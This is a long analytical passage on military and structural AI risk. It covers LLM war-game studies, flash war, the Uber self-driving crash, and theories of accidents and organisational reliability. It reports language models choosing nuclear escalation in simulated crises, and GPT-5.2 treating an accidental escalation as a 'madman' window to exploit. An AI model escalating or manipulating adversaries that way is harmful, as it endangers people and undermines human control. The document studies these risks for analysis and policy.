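One rule of the games comes closer to the idea of a war nobody chose. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would replace it with an action up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, but this figure mostly reflects the rule. If the chance is 10 per cent each time, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident.

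All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser action and an accident turned it into all-out war, but in some footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. If the main text is right, these two games show how slack disappears near the top of the escalation scale. An error of three steps there can turn a limited nuclear attack into the end of both countries, while lower down it might turn a diplomatic protest into a military threat. However, a random number caused the accidents, not an interaction between machines, and GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate most of the way to all-out war.

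The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In one scenario about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. A government that tested a model only against itself could therefore underestimate how far it would escalate against a different one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method exists to verify that an advanced model's decisions will not lead to catastrophic escalation.

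### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but object to common interpretations of his results. They argue that war games exist to study how people decide under pressure, so games between language models provide evidence about the models but very little about human crises.

They also offer an explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would pick up the threats without the doubts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise similar models on different texts. If it is correct, a model's aggression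 comes from its training text and not from speed.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) identifies the language of the instructions as another possible influence. Payne ran all his games in English, and earlier research had found that models express different values when people question them in Arabic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the subject beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

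In the simulations in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, nuclear attacks were usually limited, and the most common results were stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. These results differ less from Payne's than they seem to, because all-out war was also rare in his games, at three in 21, and his scoring always produced a winner, which ruled out stalemate.

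### Which experiments test flash war?

| Experiment | Who chose the actions | Games | Did machines react to each other at machine speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People commanding autonomous forces | 1 | Only as the game represented it |
| Rivera and colleagues | Language models | 150 | No, they took one turn per simulated day |
| Payne | Language models | 21 | No, they took simultaneous turns |

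None of these experiments directly tests whether rival machines would escalate without a human decision. RAND's comes closest, but people played the machines. The language-model games show that some models make dangerous choices when researchers ask them to lead a country. That is a good reason not to give models that role, regardless of how fast they act.

Flash war could be tested directly in a simulation. Two teams could each write control software for a simulated force and keep it secret from the other. A third team could connect the two forces, introduce a false alarm and record how often the fighting spread. It could then vary the distance between the forces, and make one side stop for human approval after a few shots, to measure how much slack prevents escalation. DARPA's 2016 hacking contest also set rival programs against each other, but it was not meant to test whether a conflict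 would spread.

Armed forces are more likely to use AI to advise commanders than to replace them. In a 2025 article for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach therefore argues for war games in which AI advises human players, who may become complacent and trust it too much. Such games would examine this automation bias, which has already affected real operations.

### AI in recent wars

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI in the war to search large amounts of data. He said that it could cut work from hours or days to seconds, according to *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a commentary published by the Singapore news channel CNA. The AI helped people prepare attacks faster in a war that their governments had already chosen to fight.

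Faster preparation can still remove slack. The same commentary cites a Georgetown University investigation, which found that one US Army corps had used AI to reduce an intelligence team from 2,000 people to 20. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining person would handle 100 times as much of it and have less time to question any one result, even if a person still had to approve every decision.

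An attack on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 children and teachers. In the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that people have mainly blamed human error, and uses the case to warn against acting quickly on faulty intelligence. On this account, bad data and human decisions caused the deaths, and no enemy machine provoked the attack. The article does not establish that AI chose the target.

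In Gaza, Israel used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets for air strikes, often with little human oversight, according to TRT World's *Rise of the military machine*. This opinion article from Turkey's state broadcaster links the systems to the high number of civilian deaths, but places the main responsibility on political leaders, who decided how to use the recommendations and how many civilian deaths to accept. Greater oversight might have prevented some of those deaths, but a pause between rival machines, the remedy for a flash war, would not have helped because the recommendations did not depend on an enemy's automated response.

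A US Navy test came closer to a loss of control. Hehir reports that a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. Three minutes was long enough for one machine to do serious damage, as Scharre's argument about delayed intervention would predict. But the test involved no opposing weapon that could respond.

None of these incidents was a flash war or a near miss. But there are few of them, and most come from air campaigns in which people used AI to choose targets, a poor setting in which to look for rival machines reacting to each other. The drone war between Russia and Ukraine and the drone attacks that India and Pakistan exchanged in May 2025 would be better places to look. Heavy drone use alone would not be enough evidence, because drones that are flown by pilots or follow fixed routes do not automatically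 react to the other side's drones. An investigator would have to find a case in which one automated attack triggered another before anyone decided to respond.

### What secrecy hides

A case of flash war would be hard to confirm. When NORAD's display showed a false attack in 1979, officers could check it against American satellites and radars. Investigators would need records from both sides to reconstruct an exchange between rival weapons, and each side would have to reveal how its software responds to an attack. Some of these records may not exist. According to Hehir, when the US military was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

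Governments also have reasons to misrepresent what happened. They may hide a malfunction to avoid embarrassment, or blame a machine for an attack they ordered. They may even present an accident as deliberate to look dangerous. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 wrote that its accidental escalation had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might expect it to act unpredictably. If a brief exchange of fire between machines destroyed only a few drones, it could therefore pass for ordinary fighting, and the public might never learn that nobody had ordered it.

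## What does "structure" add to accident and misuse?

In the late 2010s, AI policy analysts mostly divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk covers harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accident risk covers harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Maas made a similar split in 2018, between the "(ab)use" of AI and accidents. A flash war, which nobody orders, doesn't fit either category well, because both governments might want peace and every weapon might follow its instructions.

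*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) keeps the categories of accident and misuse but adds a "structural perspective". An analyst who takes this perspective examines how AI changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions, and how those incentives affect the way people build and use AI.

### Before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Analysts who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. Those who worry about accidents want engineers to build understandable systems that can handle unfamiliar conditions. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier in it.

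"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" uses the railways of 1914 as its main example. On one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves had little time to find out what their neighbours intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways helped to cause a war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

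Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk has structural causes by asking whether it would change if one person or organisation behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent some accidents, and the police can stop some criminals. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

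Suppose ten companies sell delivery robots, and each skips an expensive test that would prevent one accident a year, so together they cause ten accidents a year. If one company starts testing and keeps its customers, the total falls to nine. But if the test raises its prices and all its customers switch to the other nine companies, there will be just as many untested robots on the streets and still ten accidents. A law requiring all ten companies to run the test would prevent all ten accidents.

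### Two directions of influence

AI can change the structure in which people act. If AI helped a country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival's government might doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, it might then feel pressure to strike first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it was not yet clear how plausible this scenario was.

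They also gave less dramatic examples of harms that require neither an accident nor obvious misuse. AI might help hackers more than defenders, which would tempt governments to break into one another's networks before a crisis. It might also create monopolies by favouring large companies, make workers cheaper to replace, or make personal data easier to collect and sell.

Structure can also affect how people use AI. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could fail, but he expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Better engineering would make failure less likely but would not remove the pressure to use the weapons too early.

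Within a country, governments can change such incentives through regulation and legal liability, though regulators often lack money and expertise. Countries have no higher authority over them, so rivals have to agree on limits, monitor them and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that this is sometimes possible. Because many social scientists and historians study how bad outcomes arise that nobody wanted, Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted them to join the engineers and ethicists who advised on AI policy.

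### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to show that an apparently technical accident can have commercial causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

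The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report nine months after the article appeared. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains the braking differently.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. At 9:58 p.m. a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

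With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around an unknown object. Three-tenths of a second later, the pedestrian was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to steer around her. Uber had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Braking could no longer prevent one, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

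The car had two emergency brakes, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about only one. Volvo built the other, and Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car had no way to resolve conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its brake on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

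The other was Uber's own emergency braking, which the company had restricted for fear of false alarms. This resembles the oversensitive brake in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, but braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would not have prevented the crash. The car was then about 22 metres from the woman, and at 43 miles per hour it needed about 27 metres to stop under the hardest braking the software allowed.

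So the brake that could probably have saved her was off for a technical reason. Uber had restricted the other brake because of false alarms, but it would have acted too late anyway. The NTSB mentions neither competitors nor the chief executive when it explains these decisions, but that does not rule out commercial pressure, because the explanations came from the companies. Before Uber resumed testing that December, its engineers changed their radar frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which brake had priority. They could perhaps have done this earlier if the company had put safety ahead of speed.

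Uber's staffing provides better evidence of such a trade-off. About five months before the crash, the company reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It said a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

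The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had no safety division, and supervisors rarely checked the camera footage of operators. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that it made no sense to treat the operator as the main cause and Uber as a secondary one, because she was bound to lose vigilance after dozens of routine trips round the same route.

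The crash is not a clear structural case by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test. A more attentive operator could probably have prevented it, as could a manager who left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Better software might also have prevented it. In Uber's simulation, a software version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

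The test gives a different result for the risk of future crashes. Replacing one distracted operator would have done little to keep the next from becoming distracted, because people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Reforming Uber would also have left its competitors unchanged, and the NTSB said in draft testimony for the Senate that it remained concerned about safety culture at the many other developers. A single crash may therefore have an avoidable cause while the overall crash rate depends on incentives across the industry.

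### Perrow's structure and theirs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe name neither Perrow nor Sagan. They use "structure" to mean the incentives that people, companies and governments create for one another, which can make even a simple product dangerous. Perrow instead traced danger to how a system's parts were connected, so in his view a reactor would be dangerous even if its owner had no competitors.

The two ideas are easy to confuse, as the railways show. A timetable with no slack is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, but no failure spread through the railways in 1914. The coupling mattered because it gave governments less time and fewer choices.

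Perrow also differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe on which accidents need explaining. If a company dropped a safeguard to save money, Perrow would simply blame its managers, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask why managers kept making that choice.

The Uber crash falls on their side of this line. Several safeguards failed together, but the danger was almost entirely foreseen. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB they encountered them routinely. The company had also removed safeguards, whereas Perrow and Sagan mostly warned about the effects of adding them.

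Other authors have combined the two approaches. Maas had already done so in 2018, when he gave competition as one reason to expect normal AI accidents. An article in HSToday, a website on homeland security, warns that AI is becoming part of "tightly coupled critical systems" and that analysts must look beyond accidents and misuse. The combination makes sense if competition causes the coupling, for example when companies connect their systems or remove human checks to keep up with rivals. An author who makes this argument has to prove that competition removed the slack and that the missing slack caused the accident, because evidence of a race doesn't establish either claim.

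### A perspective or a category?

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone thought it was a mistake to treat structural risk as a third category beside accident and misuse, as people had begun to do. They read Zwetsloot and Dafoe as saying that structure is a perspective analysts can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much a particular risk would fall if the actors had different incentives.

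They described two kinds of risk that this perspective helps to explain. Some AI risks have structural causes, as when companies trade safety for performance. Others have little to do with AI directly but become more likely because of it, such as a nuclear war that starts after AI has exposed hidden missiles. The first group overlaps with accident and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone put the Uber crash in the first group and called it partly an accident, although they wrongly described the victim as a passenger.

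Some examples of structural risk involve neither malice nor incompetence. Suppose companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse lose money or wars. People might gradually lose control even though each choice to do so was sensible for the company or army that made it. Analysts who looked only for accidents and misuse would miss this danger.

A co-author later expressed doubts about the terminology in reply to a comment on the post, writing that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture. People could call a risk structural if it was "mostly" about incentives, but it was unclear what "mostly" meant.

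Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divided structural risks into antecedent structural causes, antecedent AI system causes, and harmful feedback loops. The first two seem to match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence, since "antecedent" causes are conditions that exist before the harm. Feedback loops connect them. If one company releases an AI product early, its rivals may shorten their own tests, and their early releases then pressure the first company to move even faster.

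In the first version of his abstract, Kilian called misuse and system failures "proximate" risks influenced by a larger social and technical system. He draws on research into complex systems and recommends using scenarios and simulations to study how the causes interact. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly stresses that structural risks can depend on one another.

The feedback loop is a useful addition because it implies that timing matters. A regulator may need to restrain only one company before its rivals respond, but has to slow them all afterward. But Kilian's three categories describe causes that can all contribute to the same event, so they don't make it easier to count structural risks or separate them from accidents.

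### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Others objected to the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) discussed existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or ruin its future. He argued that "accident" absolves developers of responsibility because it suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. He instead expected developers to accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, as polluters do.

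The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" can have the opposite effect when a company sells a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and saw a rhetorical case against the "structural" label, but he worried that without it, people would tell developers to be more careful and ignore the incentives that discourage care.

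Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame despite its name. He wanted to keep a distinction between AI that does what its designers intended and AI that does something they never wanted, however careless they had been. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" implies to different people, and one reader pointed out that road safety specialists are abandoning it for that reason.

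Krueger explained that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes, who agreed that there were others, imagined two countries at war whose AI systems each tried to win and killed everyone in the crossfire. The systems would have done what their owners asked, and neither country would have to be a villain.

Krueger also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as an introduction, although they had argued that it makes no sense to say what proportion of risk is structural if structure is a perspective on risk. His claim is meaningful only if structural risk is a category of risks in which incentives matter most, and he gives no way to measure how much incentives matter.

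His complaint applies more strongly to "normal accident" than to "accident". Engineers commonly use "accident" for any unplanned loss, including one caused by carelessness. A company that calls its failure a normal accident implies that careful people could not have prevented it, at least with that design. The company might omit that Perrow would still have blamed whoever chose to build such a system.

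Lawyers draw finer distinctions, and a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five levels: a person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that it might follow, fail to foresee it when they should have, or have had no reason to expect it. Only the last is an accident on this scale. Uber could hardly call its crash an accident in this sense, since the company knew about jaywalkers and about operators who used their phones. The dispute would be over whether its managers recognised the danger and accepted it (recklessness) or failed to recognise it when they should have (negligence). The NTSB did not decide this, because it does not assign legal blame.

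### What became of the labels

Later authors often treated structure as a third category alongside accident and misuse, which Clarke and Whittlestone had warned against. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks, cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last, and says that organisations that develop or deploy AI need to manage all three. But a single organisation can do little about a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

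Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means, roughly, that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Separating misalignment from mistakes splits the old accident category in two. This is justified because a system that misreads a situation needs better information or training, while one with the wrong goals might use better information to do more harm. The paper lists structural risks but focuses on misuse and misalignment, and its main proposals are technical measures a developer can apply to its own models.

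*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) replaces "structural" with "systemic", which covers effects such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. It treats accidents separately, alongside race dynamics and collective action problems. It puts autonomous weapons under misuse, although Scharre had analysed them mainly as an accident risk. Because the labels have changed, two authors can agree about a danger and still classify it differently.

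*The AI risk repository* (2024) addresses the confusion over the labels "accident", "misuse" and "structure" with a database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It avoids these labels and classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It also sorts the risks by kind of harm.

The Uber crash shows how much depends on the choice:

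| Scheme | Where the Uber crash would go | Remedy that follows most easily |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Accident | Better software and brakes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with structural causes | Rules that stop companies gaining from weaker safety |
| Kilian | Antecedent structural cause, if competition influenced Uber | Action before rivals copy one another |
| Google DeepMind | Mistake, possibly also structural | Better software, and perhaps rules for the industry |
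| *The AI risk repository* | Unintentional, with a human and an AI both plausible as the cause | None, since it only sorts risks |
| The five legal levels | Negligence or recklessness | Liability for Uber |

Some of these answers fit poorly. Google DeepMind designed its categories for harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, not for a single road death. The repository's question about timing is also hard to answer, because Uber was still developing the car while driving it on public roads.

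How a cause is labeled does not by itself determine the policy response. The NTSB named an inattentive operator as the probable cause of the Uber crash, which is far from a structural explanation. Yet none of its six recommendations was about disciplining operators, and only one went to Uber. The others asked federal and state authorities to review companies' safety plans, and an association of vehicle regulators to share the lesson with other states. At the time, companies could choose whether to send the federal regulator a report on their own safety. Only 16 had done so, while 62 had permission to test self-driving cars in California alone.

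## Would better organisations or better design prevent these accidents?

After the Uber crash, the NTSB based its recommendations on the assumption that better-run companies would have fewer crashes. Perrow doubted that good management could prevent every accident in a complex, tightly coupled system. Four other explanations are more hopeful because they trace accidents to things people could have changed: how an organisation works, how contractors write software, how engineers control a whole system, or what staff have learned to accept.

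### High reliability

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that powerful technology magnifies human failings, as a machine gun lets an angry man hurt far more people than his fists would. But Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did not accept that disasters were therefore inevitable, because some organisations had avoided them while running dangerous technology. He wanted people and AI in high-risk work to form a single high-reliability organisation. He took five habits from earlier research on such organisations and asked AI developers to build something similar into their systems:

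| Habit | What people do | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every mistake and near miss, and treat a lack of them as a sign of poor vigilance | Monitor itself, the team and the surroundings for anomalies and side effects |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in varied expertise and hold adversarial reviews | Combine varied models, so that one model's error does less damage |
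| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what the system is doing | Behave in ways the team can understand and predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising when something surprising happens | Plan with people in real time instead of following a fixed policy |
| Flexible structure | Let anyone raise an alarm and stop work | Keep track of its own expertise and the operators', and send each problem to the right person |

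Dietterich also wanted the AI to watch its human colleagues for overconfidence, inattention and hubris, and to have the power to stop work when it found them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggested that researchers might one day turn the findings about these organisations into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to powerful AI.

Dietterich thought nobody should use AI where no organisation could meet this standard. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but also received 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alerts were wrong. Dietterich could imagine the police handling this safely if someone checked each alert, but not an American officer with face recognition in a body camera, who might receive a false alert while confronting someone believed to be armed.

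Perrow would have reached the same conclusion about the body camera, since an officer in a gunfight has no slack. His defenders would object more to the AI monitor because it is another part that can fail. Combining different models protects against errors only if the models don't make the same ones, and models trained on similar data may do so.

Stopping work is also safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) made this point about aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Aborting is the only decision the sailor can make, and the aircraft can go round again because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Likewise, an AI that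 halted a missile defence system because its crew seemed overconfident might save a friendly aircraft or let a real missile through.

The example also shows a weakness in the high-reliability answer to Perrow's dilemma of control, which is to rely on a shared culture to guide local decisions. Leveson and colleagues object that local staff often lack the information about the whole system that they need to make a safe decision. Operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and sometimes caused them, and often people can tell only afterwards whether ignoring a procedure was safe.

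More broadly, Leveson and colleagues objected that the Berkeley researchers had chosen organisations with good safety records, which does not establish that the habits they saw there caused those records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their equipment changed slowly, their staff knew almost everything technical about it, and safety seldom conflicted with their other goals. The researchers visited the carriers in peacetime, when the Navy could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. AI companies have none of these advantages. They compete by changing their products, and by most accounts they don't fully understand how those products work.

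*Unsafe at any AUC* partly answers this objection. Large internet companies keep their services running even though the software changes constantly. They use a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. If a service may be unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes a month. When outages have used that up, the company can delay new features until the service is stable again. High reliability therefore does not require stable technology. But the method relies on failures that are frequent, small and easy to measure. A company could not manage catastrophes this way, because a single one would exceed any reasonable budget.

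Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, draw on both Perrow and his optimistic critics. They treat organisational risk, meaning catastrophic accidents at organisations that build or use AI, as one of four sources of danger, alongside malicious use, AI races and rogue AIs. They accept that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, but think a rigorous safety culture makes them less likely. They argue that AI developers should follow and go beyond the example of high-reliability organisations, and should use several layers of defence so that one layer covers the holes in another (the Swiss cheese model).

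*Unsafe at any AUC* criticises that model for assuming that failures are random. If one cause opens a hole in every layer, extra layers add little protection, as Sagan's analysis of common-mode failure showed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn of such a cause, a race between companies that could weaken several protections at once, for example by reducing spending on information security and leaving less time to learn how to control an AI model.

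Even organisations with strong safety rules can relax them under such pressure. The US Navy has lost one submarine since setting up its SUBSAFE programme, the *Scorpion*. It sank after the Navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service faster. An optimist can reply that the loss shows what happens when an organisation departs from its rules.

### Faults that begin with the contractor

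Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought both sides of this argument started too late, because they mostly study what happens after an armed force begins using a system. His paper *Machine Failing* cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety come at the concept stage. The Pentagon has usually bought software through the waterfall model, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its users try it only near the end. By then, confusing screens and known faults are expensive to fix, and other weaknesses remain hidden because users haven't had a chance to find them.

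His clearest example is from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

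The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but Dhahran was not a normal accident, because a single fault that engineers already understood caused it. Ding also argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it, since the gap was between soldiers and software contractors. That is less certain, because a high-reliability organisation should quickly report a fault to anyone who can act on it, and a crew that knew about this one could have restarted the computer.

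#### Four cases

Ding compared the theories using process tracing, which means checking the record of an event for the steps each theory predicts. Normal accident theory predicts new and unexpected interactions. High-reliability theory predicts mistakes that grow because operators lack skill or training. Ding's own theory predicts foreseeable problems that originate in how the software was bought and built. He looked for evidence that only his theory predicted, and for signs that poor development had caused the complexity or operator difficulties that the other theories use to explain accidents. To make the test harder, he chose accidents that other researchers had used to illustrate the other theories. He also interviewed engineers and officers who had built or tested the systems.

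On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Matt Jaffe, who had worked for the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Without one, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. But his managers had some good reasons to refuse the display, including limited screen space and the danger of giving the crew too much information.

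Perrow's theory offers another explanation of the same mistake. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Ding replies that the software should have alerted the crew to the change, and that one researcher told him risks of this type were well established. An alert would probably have helped, but that does not prove that anyone had foreseen this combination of events.

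Ding concedes that Perrow's theory fits the second Patriot shootdown in Iraq, which began with a false missile track. But he blames the way the Patriot was developed for its well-known trouble telling friends from enemies. Its contractor, Raytheon, had put off getting feedback from users until the system was nearly complete.

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, its commander had switched the steering system to a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew became confused about which station had control. The backup mode removed built-in safeguards, but the commander had become used to it, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on the equipment. Ding emphasises that the Navy had replaced mechanical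 throttles with touch screens without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines. When the Navy surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding's fourth case was a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force used planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, to schedule flights out of Kabul. The airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days, far more traffic than the software could originally handle. When the program began to fail, the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from the people using it. Ding credits Kessel Run's practice of building software in short cycles and testing each version with users.

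#### How much four cases can decide

Process tracing can correct the record of a particular accident. Ding uses it to show that engineers or users already knew about important faults in systems that other researchers had presented as examples of unforeseeable failure. His four cases cannot show how much safer one way of developing software is than another, because they include three accidents with waterfall software and one success with the newer method, but no waterfall success and no accident with the newer method.

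Suppose contractors had built nine in ten military systems by the waterfall method. Three accidents picked at random would then all involve waterfall software 73 per cent of the time, even if the method had no effect on safety. The Kabul case does not settle the matter, because planning flights is very different from identifying targets in combat. A flight-planning mistake might have left an aircraft without fuel support and forced it to land in the wrong country. Ding acknowledges both this difference and the reliance on a single mission. To compare the methods properly, researchers would need accident rates for similar systems over a similar amount of use.

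Perrow's defenders can also use some of Ding's evidence. A large system has many known faults, and engineers have to guess which ones to fix first. At Dhahran they guessed wrong about how soldiers would use the computer. Ding accepts that even users cannot anticipate every situation. Frequent updates are also risky, since each change can create an interaction that nobody has tested. *Unsafe at any AUC* mentions a faulty update to popular security software that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Ding doubts that continuous updating would suit nuclear command and control.

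### Accidents in which nothing fails

System safety, an approach developed by engineers including Nancy Leveson of MIT, also covers accidents in which every part works as intended, as might happen in a flash war.

Leveson and colleagues illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost during its descent. When its landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. Following its specification, the software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, and shut down the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all worked correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

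Reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never opens is safe but produces nothing. According to the trade magazine Control, Leveson wants industry to treat safety as a problem of control rather than failure. Engineers first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. They then either redesign the system so that it cannot enter such a state or add controls that bring it back out.

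The two online shops that kept raising each other's prices show how this might work. An engineer could define the hazard as any price above twice the normal one, and make the program stop there until a person approves an increase. The limit would work even if nobody knew how the other shop set its prices. The best reason to doubt Perrow's pessimism is that people can sometimes prevent an outcome without predicting the interaction that would cause it. The five-second trading pause in Chicago worked similarly.

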